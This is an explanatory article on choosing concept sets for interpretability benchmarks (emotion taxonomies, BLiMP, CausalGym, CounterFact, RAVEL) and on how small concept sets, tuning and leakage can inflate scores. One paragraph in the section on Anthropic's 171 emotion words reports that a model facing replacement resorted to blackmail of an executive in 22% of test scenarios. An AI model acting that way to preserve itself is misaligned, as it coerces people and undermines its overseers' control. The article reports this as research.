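# Choosing the concepts on which interpretability methods are tested, and how small concept sets can be gamed

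## What a concept benchmark tests and how it can be gamed

A concept benchmark is a standard test for methods that explain what goes on inside a language model. It consists of a list of concepts (such as joy, past tense or deception), texts or prompts for each one, and a scoring rule. Researchers run a method on every concept and average the scores to compare it with other methods. The average depends on the method, but also on which concepts are on the list, how many there are, and whether the people who built the method had seen them before.

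### Activations, concepts and methods

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a long vector of unlabeled numbers called an activation. A concept is a property of text or of a model's state that a person can name. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give examples that include words starting with "anti-", direct objects, and legal terminology. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, give a formal definition that fits many methods. They define a concept as a function that takes an activation and returns a number, which is positive when the concept is active. In the simplest case, the function is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the concept corresponds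 to a direction in the space of activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled texts to detect one concept. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, so that the output expresses the concept. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the mean activation over texts without the concept from the mean over texts with it, then multiplying the difference by a chosen strength. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Somebody then has to work out which feature, if any, corresponds to a given concept, such as past tense.

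Activation describers, the newest family, are language models trained to put another model's activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations into the prompt of a fine-tuned copy of the model and ask it a question in plain English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained without labelled answers. One network describes the activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original.

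### Three tasks

In detection, the method gives each text a number, and the texts that express the concept should get higher numbers than the rest.

In steering, researchers change a model's activations during generation and grade the output, usually with an LLM judge, a language model that follows a written rubric. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, but a zero on any criterion makes the score 0. The formula is meant to penalize excessive steering, since a strong enough change to the activations will get the concept into almost any text but leave the text useless.

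Description is harder to score, because someone must decide whether free text is right. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty models, each trained by earlier researchers to hint at a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. They gave the oracle the activations and a single question, then checked whether the answer named the word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The failures are ambiguous because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses, a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle being able to put it into words.

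Success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Wu and colleagues' linear probes averaged 0.940 out of 1 in detection but 0.098 out of 2 in steering.

### From six sentences to a benchmark score

Take past tense. The positive examples are sentences in the past tense, and the ordinary negatives are sentences about anything at all in another tense. A hard negative is close to the concept in wording or topic but does not express it: "The painted door faces the street" contains a word that looks like a past-tense verb and is an adjective. Suppose that a probe gives six sentences these (invented) scores:

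| Sentence | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She walked home. | positive | 0.92 |
| They sold the boat. | positive | 0.81 |
| He put the keys on the table. | positive | 0.40 |
| The painted door faces the street. | hard negative | 0.65 |
| The train leaves at nine. | negative | 0.15 |
| Add two eggs and stir. | negative | 0.08 |

The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative. It equals the fraction of positive-negative pairs that the detector puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. "Walked" and "sold" score above all three negatives, which gives six correct pairs. "Put", whose past form is identical to its base form, scores above the train and the eggs but below the painted door, which gives two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. Only the order of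 the scores matters, so a detector whose scores all fell between 0.01 and 0.02 could do just as well.

With the same probe, replacing the painted door with another easy sentence that scores 0.10 raises the AUROC to 9/9. If we instead replace the train and the eggs with two more sentences of the painted-door kind, scoring 0.55 and 0.50, "put" loses all its comparisons and the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

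The choice of concepts similarly affects the mean score across concepts. If the same kind of probe scores 0.97 on joy, 0.95 on a country's capital, 0.89 on past tense and 0.55 on deception, the mean is 0.84. Replacing deception with "text in French" would raise the mean to 0.95 if the probe scored 1.00 on it.

Researchers were choosing lists of test concepts before they worked on large language models, and two 2017 papers on image classifiers did it in opposite ways. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several labelled image collections into one broad vocabulary of objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports 1,197 classes, each with at least ten samples. For each unit of a network, the researchers marked the image regions where its activation was in the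 top 0.5%, then divided the area where those regions overlapped a labelled concept by the area of their union. They counted the unit as a detector of that concept if the result was above 0.04.

Even this large vocabulary had gaps, and Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept outside it would score badly. The problem showed up when they had human raters check the labels. At the highest layer tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. At the lowest layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because the colours and textures in the vocabulary fitted only a minority of the units there.

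Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user pick the concepts. Their method, TCAV, takes a set of example images, as few as 30 in some of their experiments, and finds the direction that separates their activations from those of random images. It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. The candidate concepts for zebras were "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". Since random images also produce a direction, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose results were not consistently different from chance. A few chosen concepts suit an analyst with a question about zebras but are a poor basis for ranking methods in general, so later benchmarks have had to include more concepts without trying to cover every possible one.

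### New examples and new concepts

When a probe is trained on some past-tense sentences and tested on others, a good score shows that it detects past tense in new examples. But papers usually make a wider claim, for instance that one family of methods detects concepts better than another, which extends to concepts nobody has tested yet. The sample for such a claim is the set of concepts tested. Another thousand past-tense sentences would make the past-tense score more precise but add no evidence about other concepts, such as deception. The cleanest evidence comes from held-out concepts, which the method's developers do not see until the final scoring.

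If a method fits a new direction to each concept's own examples, holding concepts out means fixing the procedure and all its settings before seeing the new concepts. Other methods must handle a new concept without any examples. Wu and colleagues trained a network to turn a concept's written description into a direction, and tested it on 500 concepts left out of its training. On the smaller of two models, directions fitted to labelled examples scored 0.965 for detection and 0.509 for steering, while the network's directions scored 0.945 and 0.415. On the larger model, detection fell from 0.966 to 0.965 and steering from 0.630 to 0.466. The network's directions were almost as good as the fitted ones at detecting new concepts, but their steering scores were roughly a fifth to a quarter lower. Testing only on new sentences could not have revealed this difference.

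Test concepts can also be new to different degrees. Karvonen and colleagues observe that earlier activation describers had passed tests on SAE features or user attributes missing from their training data, but those were new examples of a familiar kind. Their own tests use a different task, with activations from fine-tuned models that were not used in the oracle's training.

### Five routes to a misleading score

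Gaming here means raising a benchmark score, intentionally or not, without improving what the score is meant to measure. Most gaming doesn't require intent. A team that spends a year developing a method and testing it on the same twenty concepts will keep the changes that help on those twenty, and some of those changes won't help on any others.

The most common way to game a concept benchmark is to tune settings on the test concepts. Almost every method has settings, such as which layer to use, how hard to steer and how to word the question. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths for each concept, pick the best on five instructions and report the score on five others. This sensibly guards against luck with particular instructions, but each concept still gets its own best strength, so a user who steers towards a new concept at a fixed strength should expect worse results. Karvonen and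 colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tasks and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. They report this choice, and two questions leave little room for tuning, but the question was still chosen to suit those tasks.

A method may also have been trained on the test concepts or near copies of them. This risk is especially high for activation describers because their training data are so broad. The oracle's training data include seven classification tasks turned into yes/no questions, covering properties such as sentiment and the truth of statements, so a good result on joy would be little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar concepts. Removing exact matches from the training data isn't enough, because similar concepts can remain. For example, the list of about 16,000 concepts that Wu and colleagues used to train their description-to-direction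 network has at least five separate entries about errors in code or system operations, so removing one would still leave the others.

Shortcuts in the test texts are harder to notice. If the past-tense sentences came from novels and the others from instruction manuals, a detector of fiction would score close to 1 even if it did not respond to tense. In *AxBench*, a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, averaged 0.914 in detection, against 0.942 for the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute this kind of success to statistical biases in text generated by language models. Classifiers may also be able to exploit differences between two models' writing, since one language model wrote the positives and another wrote the ordinary negatives.

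Researchers can also raise a benchmark score by choosing which concepts to include after seeing the results. Dropping deception from the four concepts above raises the mean from 0.84 to 0.94. There is usually a plausible reason for dropping a concept, such as noisy labels or an inconsistent judge. The reason may be true, but high-scoring concepts such as joy, at 0.97, should then get the same inspection, and they rarely do. Using a stated rule is much better than deciding by eye. Kim and colleagues used a significance test, and the results it removed included high scores for "dotted" on zebras. Their charts still show only the concepts that passed, so readers see a selected set.

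The last route, answering from general knowledge instead of the activation, mostly concerns describers, which are language models and can guess. If a describer can see a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer "Paris" doesn't show that it read the activation taken from that sentence. Keeping the answer out of the text, as with the secret words, removes the easiest guesses, but when the secret is the user's gender and there are two possible answers, a blind guess still has an even chance of being right. A describer can also give vague answers, many of which a lenient judge could pass. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

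A description can be scored without a judge, by how well a second network rebuilds the activation from it, but nothing in that objective forces the individual claims to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) starts from this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it by ranking rival accounts of an activation by how well each one served to rebuild it. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent rivals that falsified one, two or four of its claims, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A description that gets the topic right and fills in the details with plausible guesses could therefore pass the first, easier test. More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found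 that all their evaluations improved early in training, but that extended training then hurt performance on some of the auditing tasks for which people want such descriptions.

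## Concept sets drawn from research on emotion and syntax

A researcher who picks test concepts by hand may unintentionally favour easy ones. Using a taxonomy that other people published for their own reasons removes much of that choice. Psychologists have spent decades classifying emotions, and linguists have done the same for grammar, so both fields offer ready-made lists. Whether a comment is correctly labelled as remorseful depends on how readers interpret it, while a grammatical rule determines whether a verb agrees with its subject.

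### How many emotions there are

The shortest list in common use comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued in *Are there basic emotions?* (1992) and related papers that all humans evolved a small set of distinct emotions. Language researchers usually take six from his work: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Much of the evidence came from studies of facial expressions. In a study published in 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen told short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the photographed face that fitted each story. Most picked the expected face, though they did not reliably tell fear from surprise. Joy is the only clearly positive emotion of the six, so a benchmark built on this list could not test whether a method can tell gratitude from pride.

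In *A general psychoevolutionary theory of emotion* (1980), Robert Plutchik derived eight primary emotions from theory, linking each to a problem that any animal must solve, such as fear to escaping danger. The eight form four pairs of opposites: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, and anticipation and surprise. His wheel of emotions places similar ones side by side, gives each three strengths (such as annoyance, anger and rage), and treats other emotions as mixtures, so that love is joy plus trust. Some datasets use the eight directly, including CARER, a collection of tweets described in *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025).

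Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner derived the number of emotion categories from data. For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), they showed 2,185 short videos to 853 people and asked what each video made them feel. They looked for distinctions that different groups of viewers drew consistently and found 27 categories, including nostalgia, awe and empathic pain. The number depends on the material. Cowen and various co-authors found 13 kinds of emotion in music, 12 in tone of voice, 24 in wordless sounds such as laughs and 28 in facial expressions. None of these studies used written text, which is what language models process.

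### GoEmotions and its annotators

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) adapted this work to text. Its dataset contains 58,009 English comments from the discussion site Reddit, each labeled with one or more of 27 emotions or as "neutral". The list of emotions only partly matches Cowen and Keltner's. For example, it adds gratitude and remorse and omits awe and nostalgia. Twelve of the emotions are positive, eleven negative and four ambiguous (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise).

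*Only ChatGPT gets me* reports that Demszky and colleagues began with 56 candidate emotions and revised the list over two pilot rounds of 3,000 and 2,000 comments. They dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness because raters seldom chose them, confused them with other emotions or could not detect them in text. They added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse, which raters had suggested or the researchers had found while reading the comments. These revisions were sensible for a dataset, but they removed some hard categories before anyone used the list as a benchmark.

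Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined when the first three had no emotion in common. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of comments, but some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, especially since each could pick several labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Across the 27 emotions it averages 0.29, and only gratitude, love, amusement and admiration exceed 0.4. The table lists eight of the emotions with the word most strongly tied to each. The last column is the F1 score of a fine-tuned BERT language model. F1 combines the share of the model's detections that were right with the share of true cases that it found.

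| Emotion | Kappa | Strongest word cue | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | thanks | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | love | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.47 | lol | 0.80 |
| Fear | 0.39 | scared | 0.60 |
| Remorse | 0.36 | sorry | 0.66 |
| Joy | 0.30 | happy | 0.51 |
| Pride | 0.15 | proud | 0.36 |
| Grief | 0.10 | died | 0.00 |

Raters tend to agree on an emotion when writers name it or use a stock phrase for it, and classifiers find these emotions easily too. A benchmark limited to categories with reliable labels would therefore contain mostly emotions that a keyword search can find. Including grief and pride would add labels on which raters often disagree. Frequency also matters, since admiration is thirty times as common in the data as grief.

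### Categories or dimensions

Some psychologists don't think emotions come in distinct kinds. James Russell's *A circumplex model of affect* (1980) places emotion words around a circle defined by two dimensions, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, calm is pleasant and low, and gloom is unpleasant and low. On this view, "joy" and "gratitude" name nearby regions of a continuous space. One difficulty is that fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet people rarely confuse them.

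Cowen and Keltner concluded that category names captured viewers' reports better than ratings of valence and arousal did. The GoEmotions labels give some support to both approaches. Demszky and colleagues tested how many separate dimensions raters' judgments contained, and found that all 27 were statistically significant. But when they grouped the emotions by how often they occurred together, the largest groups roughly matched positive and negative emotions, and pairs that differ mainly in strength, such as annoyance and anger, were next to each other.

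The dispute affects how a benchmark should choose its negatives. Suppose that a test of joy draws its negatives equally from the other 26 GoEmotions categories, and that a detector responds only to whether a text is positive. Eleven of the 26 categories are positive, so the detector gives their texts the same score as joy texts and gives texts from the other fifteen a lower score. Its AUROC is (15 + 11 × 0.5) / 26, or 0.79, although it cannot tell joy from relief. If the negatives come only from the other positive categories, the AUROC falls to 0.5. A set built on the categorical view therefore needs negatives from neighbouring categories. A set built on the dimensional view would instead need numerical labels, such as a valence rating for each text, and texts from all parts of the circle.

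### The 171 words in Anthropic's study

For Anthropic's influential *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers compiled their own list of 171 words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", instead of starting from one of these taxonomies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

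Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the steps. There were twelve stories for each pairing of 100 topics with 171 emotions, or 205,200 stories in total. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. Finally, they removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. Because of the subtraction, every emotion's vector depends on the rest of the list. If the list had contained more words for misery, the mean would have shifted, and so would the vector for "happy".

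Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the vectors formed intuitive groups. The direction along which they varied most explained about 27% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The next direction explained about 14% and had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. The human ratings covered only 45 of the 171 words. These results fit Russell's circle, but they don't show that the model represents emotion by two numbers, because the two directions leave about 59% of the variance unexplained.

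Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model without assistant training, using the same words and newly written stories. Valence correlated at 0.72 and arousal at 0.67, which appear close to the original results. However, he did not count the arousal result as replicated, because it held only with all 171 words and only in late layers. A researcher using a shorter list might have concluded that the model had no arousal axis. The families were also only partly stable, since about a third of the words changed groups when the clustering started from a different random seed. Some of the structure was present even without the stories. In the vectors the model assigns to single tokens before it processes any context, valence correlated at 0.48, but arousal at only 0.18.

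The choice of texts can affect the results even when the list of concepts stays the same. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used the same 171 words with two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each model write its own set of stories. The best correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 for every combination of model and stories. For arousal, both models reached more than 0.40 on Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 on Apertus's. The story sets were small, with nine stories per emotion.

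Anthropic's list also includes emotions that a standard taxonomy can leave out. Anthropic tested an early version of the model on a suite of scenarios that gave it an opening for blackmail. In one, the model learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across the suite, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector to its activations raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Neither emotion is among the final 27 in GoEmotions, whose pilot rounds removed calmness and four other categories. A benchmark based on those 27 would have had no item for the two states that mattered most in this experiment.

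### What linguists offer

Grammar has several inventories of categories that serve different purposes, though no dispute quite like the one over how many emotions exist. The broadest inventory is Universal Dependencies, a collaborative project that annotates sentences in well over a hundred languages under one scheme. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme, in which annotators link each word to the word it depends on and name the relation, such as subject or object. There are 37 such relations and 17 parts of speech, plus features such as tense and number. The categories are a compromise among linguists who wanted labels that work across languages, and some choices are still debatable. For example, the scheme attaches a preposition to its noun, while many theories of grammar do the reverse.

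Benchmark designers can take "direct object" or "past tense" directly from these annotations, but they have to read the guidelines first. The English data also mark past participles as past tense, so a search for that feature alone would return "walked" in "she has walked" and possibly "painted" in "the painted door". To exclude participles, the search must also require a finite verb, one that can be the only verb in a clause.

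Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What You Can Cram into a Single … Vector*, built ten classification tasks for probes, using properties they chose themselves. Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence (its length and which words it contains). Three concern syntax, such as the depth of the parse tree and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The other five, which they called semantic, include the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 for the final test. For tense, they made sure that no target verb form in the test sentences had been a target in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that "walked" is past. An automatic parser supplied many of the labels, and its mistakes became errors in the data.

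BLiMP, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2020), covers English grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into twelve phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, ellipsis and the conditions under which English allows words like "ever". A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists. The researchers then asked people to choose the better sentence in a sample of pairs from each set. The majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual choices did so 88.6% of the time. Choosing between two sentences is easier than choosing among 27 emotions, but correcting 88.6% for guessing still gives about 0.77, slightly above the kappa for gratitude, the best category in GoEmotions.

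The 67 sets cover the twelve phenomena unevenly. Eight sets test agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") and two test ellipsis, so a plain average over sets gives this kind of agreement four times the weight of ellipsis. Averaging within each phenomenon first would remove this imbalance.

### From a grammatical rule to a known answer

English has a rule that a present-tense verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, even when another noun stands closer. This gives the pair:

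- The nurse near the windows smiles.
- The nurse near the windows smile.

The first sentence is right because "nurse" is singular, so researchers don't need to ask people for their opinions. A language model passes the test if it assigns a higher probability to the first sentence than to the second. A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail, because "windows" is plural.

So far this tests the model's grammar, not anybody's explanation of the model. CausalGym, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), takes the further step. It turns 29 grammatical tests into experiments on activations. In the nurse example, the experiment would run as follows:

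1. The researcher runs the model on "The nurse near the windows" and on "The nurses near the windows", and saves the activations from both.
2. The explanation method proposes a direction that is supposed to carry the number of the subject.
3. In the first run, the researcher replaces the part of the activation that lies along this direction with the corresponding part from the second run, and leaves the rest alone.
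4. If the direction does carry the subject's number, the model should now favour "smile".

Suppose the model originally gives "smiles" a probability of 0.06 and "smile" 0.01, so the odds of the singular are 6 to 1. After the swap, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, and the odds are 0.4 to 1. The odds have fallen by a factor of 15, and the CausalGym score is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 2.7. A direction with no effect would score 0. This score is calculated from the model's probabilities for the two verb forms, without an LLM judge, which removes one source of error.

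Arora and colleagues ran the test on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search did best, ahead of probes and differences between means. It learns its direction by trying swaps and adjusting the direction so that they move the output the right way. Some advantage was to be expected, since the method trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark scores, and that advantage alone does not show that it finds better explanations in general.

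### One emotion and one construction as test items

GoEmotions defines remorse as "Regret or guilty feeling". This doesn't specify whose feeling counts, but raters were instructed to identify the emotion that the writer expresses. A workable definition is therefore "the writer feels regret or guilt about something the writer did or failed to do".

The positive examples should include some sentences that express remorse without the usual vocabulary. "Sorry" is the strongest cue for remorse in the data, but it can also express sadness, and English speakers use it to disagree politely. The hard negatives should include these other uses of "sorry", as well as sentences about similar emotions and other people's guilt.

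| Sentence | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry I shouted at you yesterday. | positive | usual wording |
| She waited two hours because I forgot. I feel sick about it. | positive | no cue word |
| Sorry, but that's the wrong train. | hard negative | "sorry" without regret |
| My grandmother died in March and the house is so quiet. | hard negative | grief, with no guilt |
| I tripped on stage and everyone saw. | hard negative | embarrassment |
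| He should regret what he did to them. | hard negative | mentions another person's guilt |

For the label check, several people who don't know the intended answers read the sentences in random order and apply the definition. The designer might keep a sentence when four out of five agree with the intended label, and should report how many sentences failed and of which kind. Otherwise, the check could remove all the positive sentences that lack a cue word, which readers find hardest to label, without anyone noticing. A method could then pass the test just by detecting the word "sorry".

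One of the phenomena in BLiMP is the licensing of "ever". In a plain statement, "ever" needs a negative expression such as "no" or "nobody" earlier in the sentence, in the right structural position. The concept can be defined as "the sentence contains 'ever' in a position where English grammar permits it". Questions also permit "ever", so "Has any student ever complained?" is a positive example without a negative word. "Some student has ever complained" is an easy negative example, because nothing in it could license "ever".

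The hard negatives come from moving "no" to the wrong place:

- Positive: No student that the teacher likes has ever complained.
- Hard negative: The student that no teacher likes has ever complained.

Ignoring capitalization, the two sentences contain the same nine words, and "ever" is the eighth word in both. A classifier that only counts words must give them the same score, so it gets an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs. Similar pairs can't be built for remorse, because any change that removes the guilt also changes the vocabulary.

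The rule supplies the label, but it is still worth checking with human raters. Readers in a hurry sometimes accept the second sentence, as psycholinguists have found with similar examples, so raters should see both sentences side by side and choose the better one, as they did for BLiMP. This helps catch templates that produce nonsense and rules that speakers don't follow. For each set, Warstadt and colleagues required a majority of raters to agree with the intended answer on at least four of five sampled pairs, and only two sets failed.

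### The case for and against a taxonomy

The best reason to use a taxonomy is that its creators had no stake in how the interpretability method performs. Ekman, for example, did not choose his six emotions for how well linear probes detect them. Using the whole list also leaves researchers much less freedom to choose favorable concepts. There are more than eight million ways to pick ten of the 27 GoEmotions categories, and some of them will make almost any method look good. A published list also has a stated scope, so a reader of a BLiMP result can look up which constructions BLiMP covers and see that all of them are English.

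A researcher can still choose the taxonomy and how finely to divide it. Demszky and colleagues scored BERT on the same comments at three levels of detail. The average F1 was 0.46 over the 27 emotions and neutral, 0.64 when they merged the emotions into Ekman's six, and 0.69 when they merged them into positive, negative and ambiguous. A researcher who picked the level after seeing the scores could report a gain of 0.23 without making the classifier any better at reading emotions. Researchers therefore need to settle the taxonomy, its level and the source of the texts before the first run.

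The most serious objection is that people made these categories for people. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a fixed set of concepts can miss representations a model has learned that no human would think to look for. Equally troublesome, if a method finds no direction for "realization", the method may be poor, or the model may have nothing that corresponds to the category. Grammar partly avoids this problem, since a researcher can first check that the model gives the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability. A model that does so must be using some information that distinguishes the two sentences, although it might not store that information the way a linguist would describe it.

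Noisy labels also make scores harder to interpret. If a tenth of the sentences marked as positive actually lack the concept, a perfect detector ranks those sentences above the negative ones only half the time, which limits its AUROC to 0.95. A detector that has learned the raters' habits could score higher than one that tracks the emotion. The amount of noise also differs between categories, so a method may score lower on grief than on gratitude mainly because the grief labels are noisier.

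GoEmotions and BLiMP have been public since 2020, so later language models may have trained on their sentences and labels. A designer can keep the categories and write new sentences, as Hollowell did with his stories. He checked 300 of them by hand and judged that 298 showed the intended emotion and that none named it. He was the only checker, though. The results from Apertus and Gemma also suggest using more than one writer.

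The categories also overlap. Tests on annoyance and anger measure much the same ability, as do two of BLiMP's eight sets on determiners and nouns. Results on 27 emotions or 67 sets therefore provide less evidence than results on the same number of unrelated concepts would.

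## Concept sets drawn from factual relations and from lists of harms

A fact is easier to label than an emotion, since anyone can look up which country Paris is in. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple: a subject (Paris), a relation (is in the country of) and an object (France). The relation serves as the concept, each subject is an example, and the object is that example's value.

A fact is a poor test item if the model never learned it. Feldhus and Kopf observe that a model probably cannot represent a concept that was not in its training data. Researchers who use factual relations therefore need to check which facts the model has learned, and their methods for doing so vary.

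### CounterFact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact dataset to test methods that overwrite a fact inside a model. The dataset contains 21,919 records, an average of 645 per relation, which works out to 34 relations. Its facts come from ParaRel, an earlier collection with several phrasings of each fact, and from the public database Wikidata (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, 2024).

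One record specifies an edit that moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After the edit, the model should give "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", both for the original wording and for two paraphrases. The record also includes ten neighbouring prompts about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which "Ankara" should remain more probable. These prompts measure selectivity, the degree to which acting on one thing leaves others unchanged. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the model GPT-J on each new fact, the new answer became more probable than the old one for every original wording and for 96.6% of the paraphrases. By those two measures alone, this crude method would have looked nearly perfect, but the correct answer was more probable for only 10.3% of the neighbouring prompts, down from 83.0% before the edit.

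The editing test includes facts that the model gets wrong. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%. These records matter little when testing whether an edit works, but a study of how a model represents the facts it has learned has to remove them first.

### Forty-seven relations

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took 20 relations from CounterFact and six from Wikidata, then wrote another 21 themselves. For each fact, they showed the model eight solved examples of the relation and kept the fact only if the model then predicted the first token of the object. For GPT-J, this left about half of the 11,089 facts.

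| Category | Relations | Facts | Kept for GPT-J | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | company and its CEO |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit and its colour |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | verb and its past tense |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation and gender |

In the bias category, an answer counts as "correct" if it matches a stereotype, such as pairing "doctor" with "man". The filter keeps the stereotypes that the model reproduces, so these labels describe the model's associations rather than facts about the world.

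Filtering also means that each model is tested on a different set of facts. Of the 994 facts about people's mothers, about 84 remained for GPT-2 XL, 183 for GPT-J and 614 for LLaMA-13B. The people left for the weakest model are probably the most famous, so scores on this relation can differ between models for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a model retrieves facts by a simple rule. The rule multiplies the activation at the subject's last token by a matrix and adds a vector, and each relation has its own matrix and vector. They estimated both from eight examples by measuring how small changes in the subject's activation affected the activation that the model decodes into its answer. A relation's faithfulness score is the share of new subjects for which this linear rule predicts the same object as the full model.

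For GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.59 over the relations and exceeded 0.6 for almost half of them. It was 0.93 for adjectives and their superlatives. For companies and their CEOs, none of the linear methods tested scored above 0.06, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies. Relations whose objects are names of people or companies scored lowest, perhaps because there are so many possible answers. Models would therefore appear to retrieve facts linearly on a benchmark made up of superlatives and capitals, but not on one made up of CEOs and parents.

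### Changing the country of Paris

A method that seems to isolate a model's representation of a city's country may have isolated its representation of the whole city. If the method replaces everything the model represents about Paris with everything it represents about Tokyo, the country will change from France to Japan, but so will the language and the continent. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed to detect this error.

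RAVEL covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), with 23 attributes in total. The six attributes for cities are country, language, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone. To filter out unknown facts, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompt wordings on which the model, Llama 2 7B, was most accurate, which left 2,800 of 6,828 entities. They selected whole entities and wordings instead of individual facts, so a few unknown facts remained. The model answered 94% to 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type.

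Suppose that a method claims to have found the part of the activation that carries a city's country. The test runs as follows:

1. The model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher saves the activation at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. The model reads "Paris is in the country of", which it would normally complete with "France". At the last token of "Paris", the researcher replaces only the supposed country part of the activation with the same part from the Tokyo run.
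3. If the model now answers "Japan", the replacement has had the intended effect.
4. The researcher makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak" and "Paris is in the continent of". The answers should still be "French" and "Europe". Latitude, longitude and time zone should stay the same too.

The cause score is the share of replacements in step 3 that produce the new city's value. The isolation score is the share of answers in step 4 that stay correct, averaged over the other five attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. These are the results for the country attribute, in percent, on cities that the methods had not seen in training:

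| Method | Cause | Isolation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained probe | 55.8 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| SAE | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| Distributed alignment search | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Multi-task version of the search | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |

Distributed alignment search, which also did best on CausalGym, learns which part of the activation to replace to change the country. It often succeeds, but it usually changes other attributes too. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version is also penalized during training when the other answers change. This lowers its cause score somewhat but raises its isolation score by far more.

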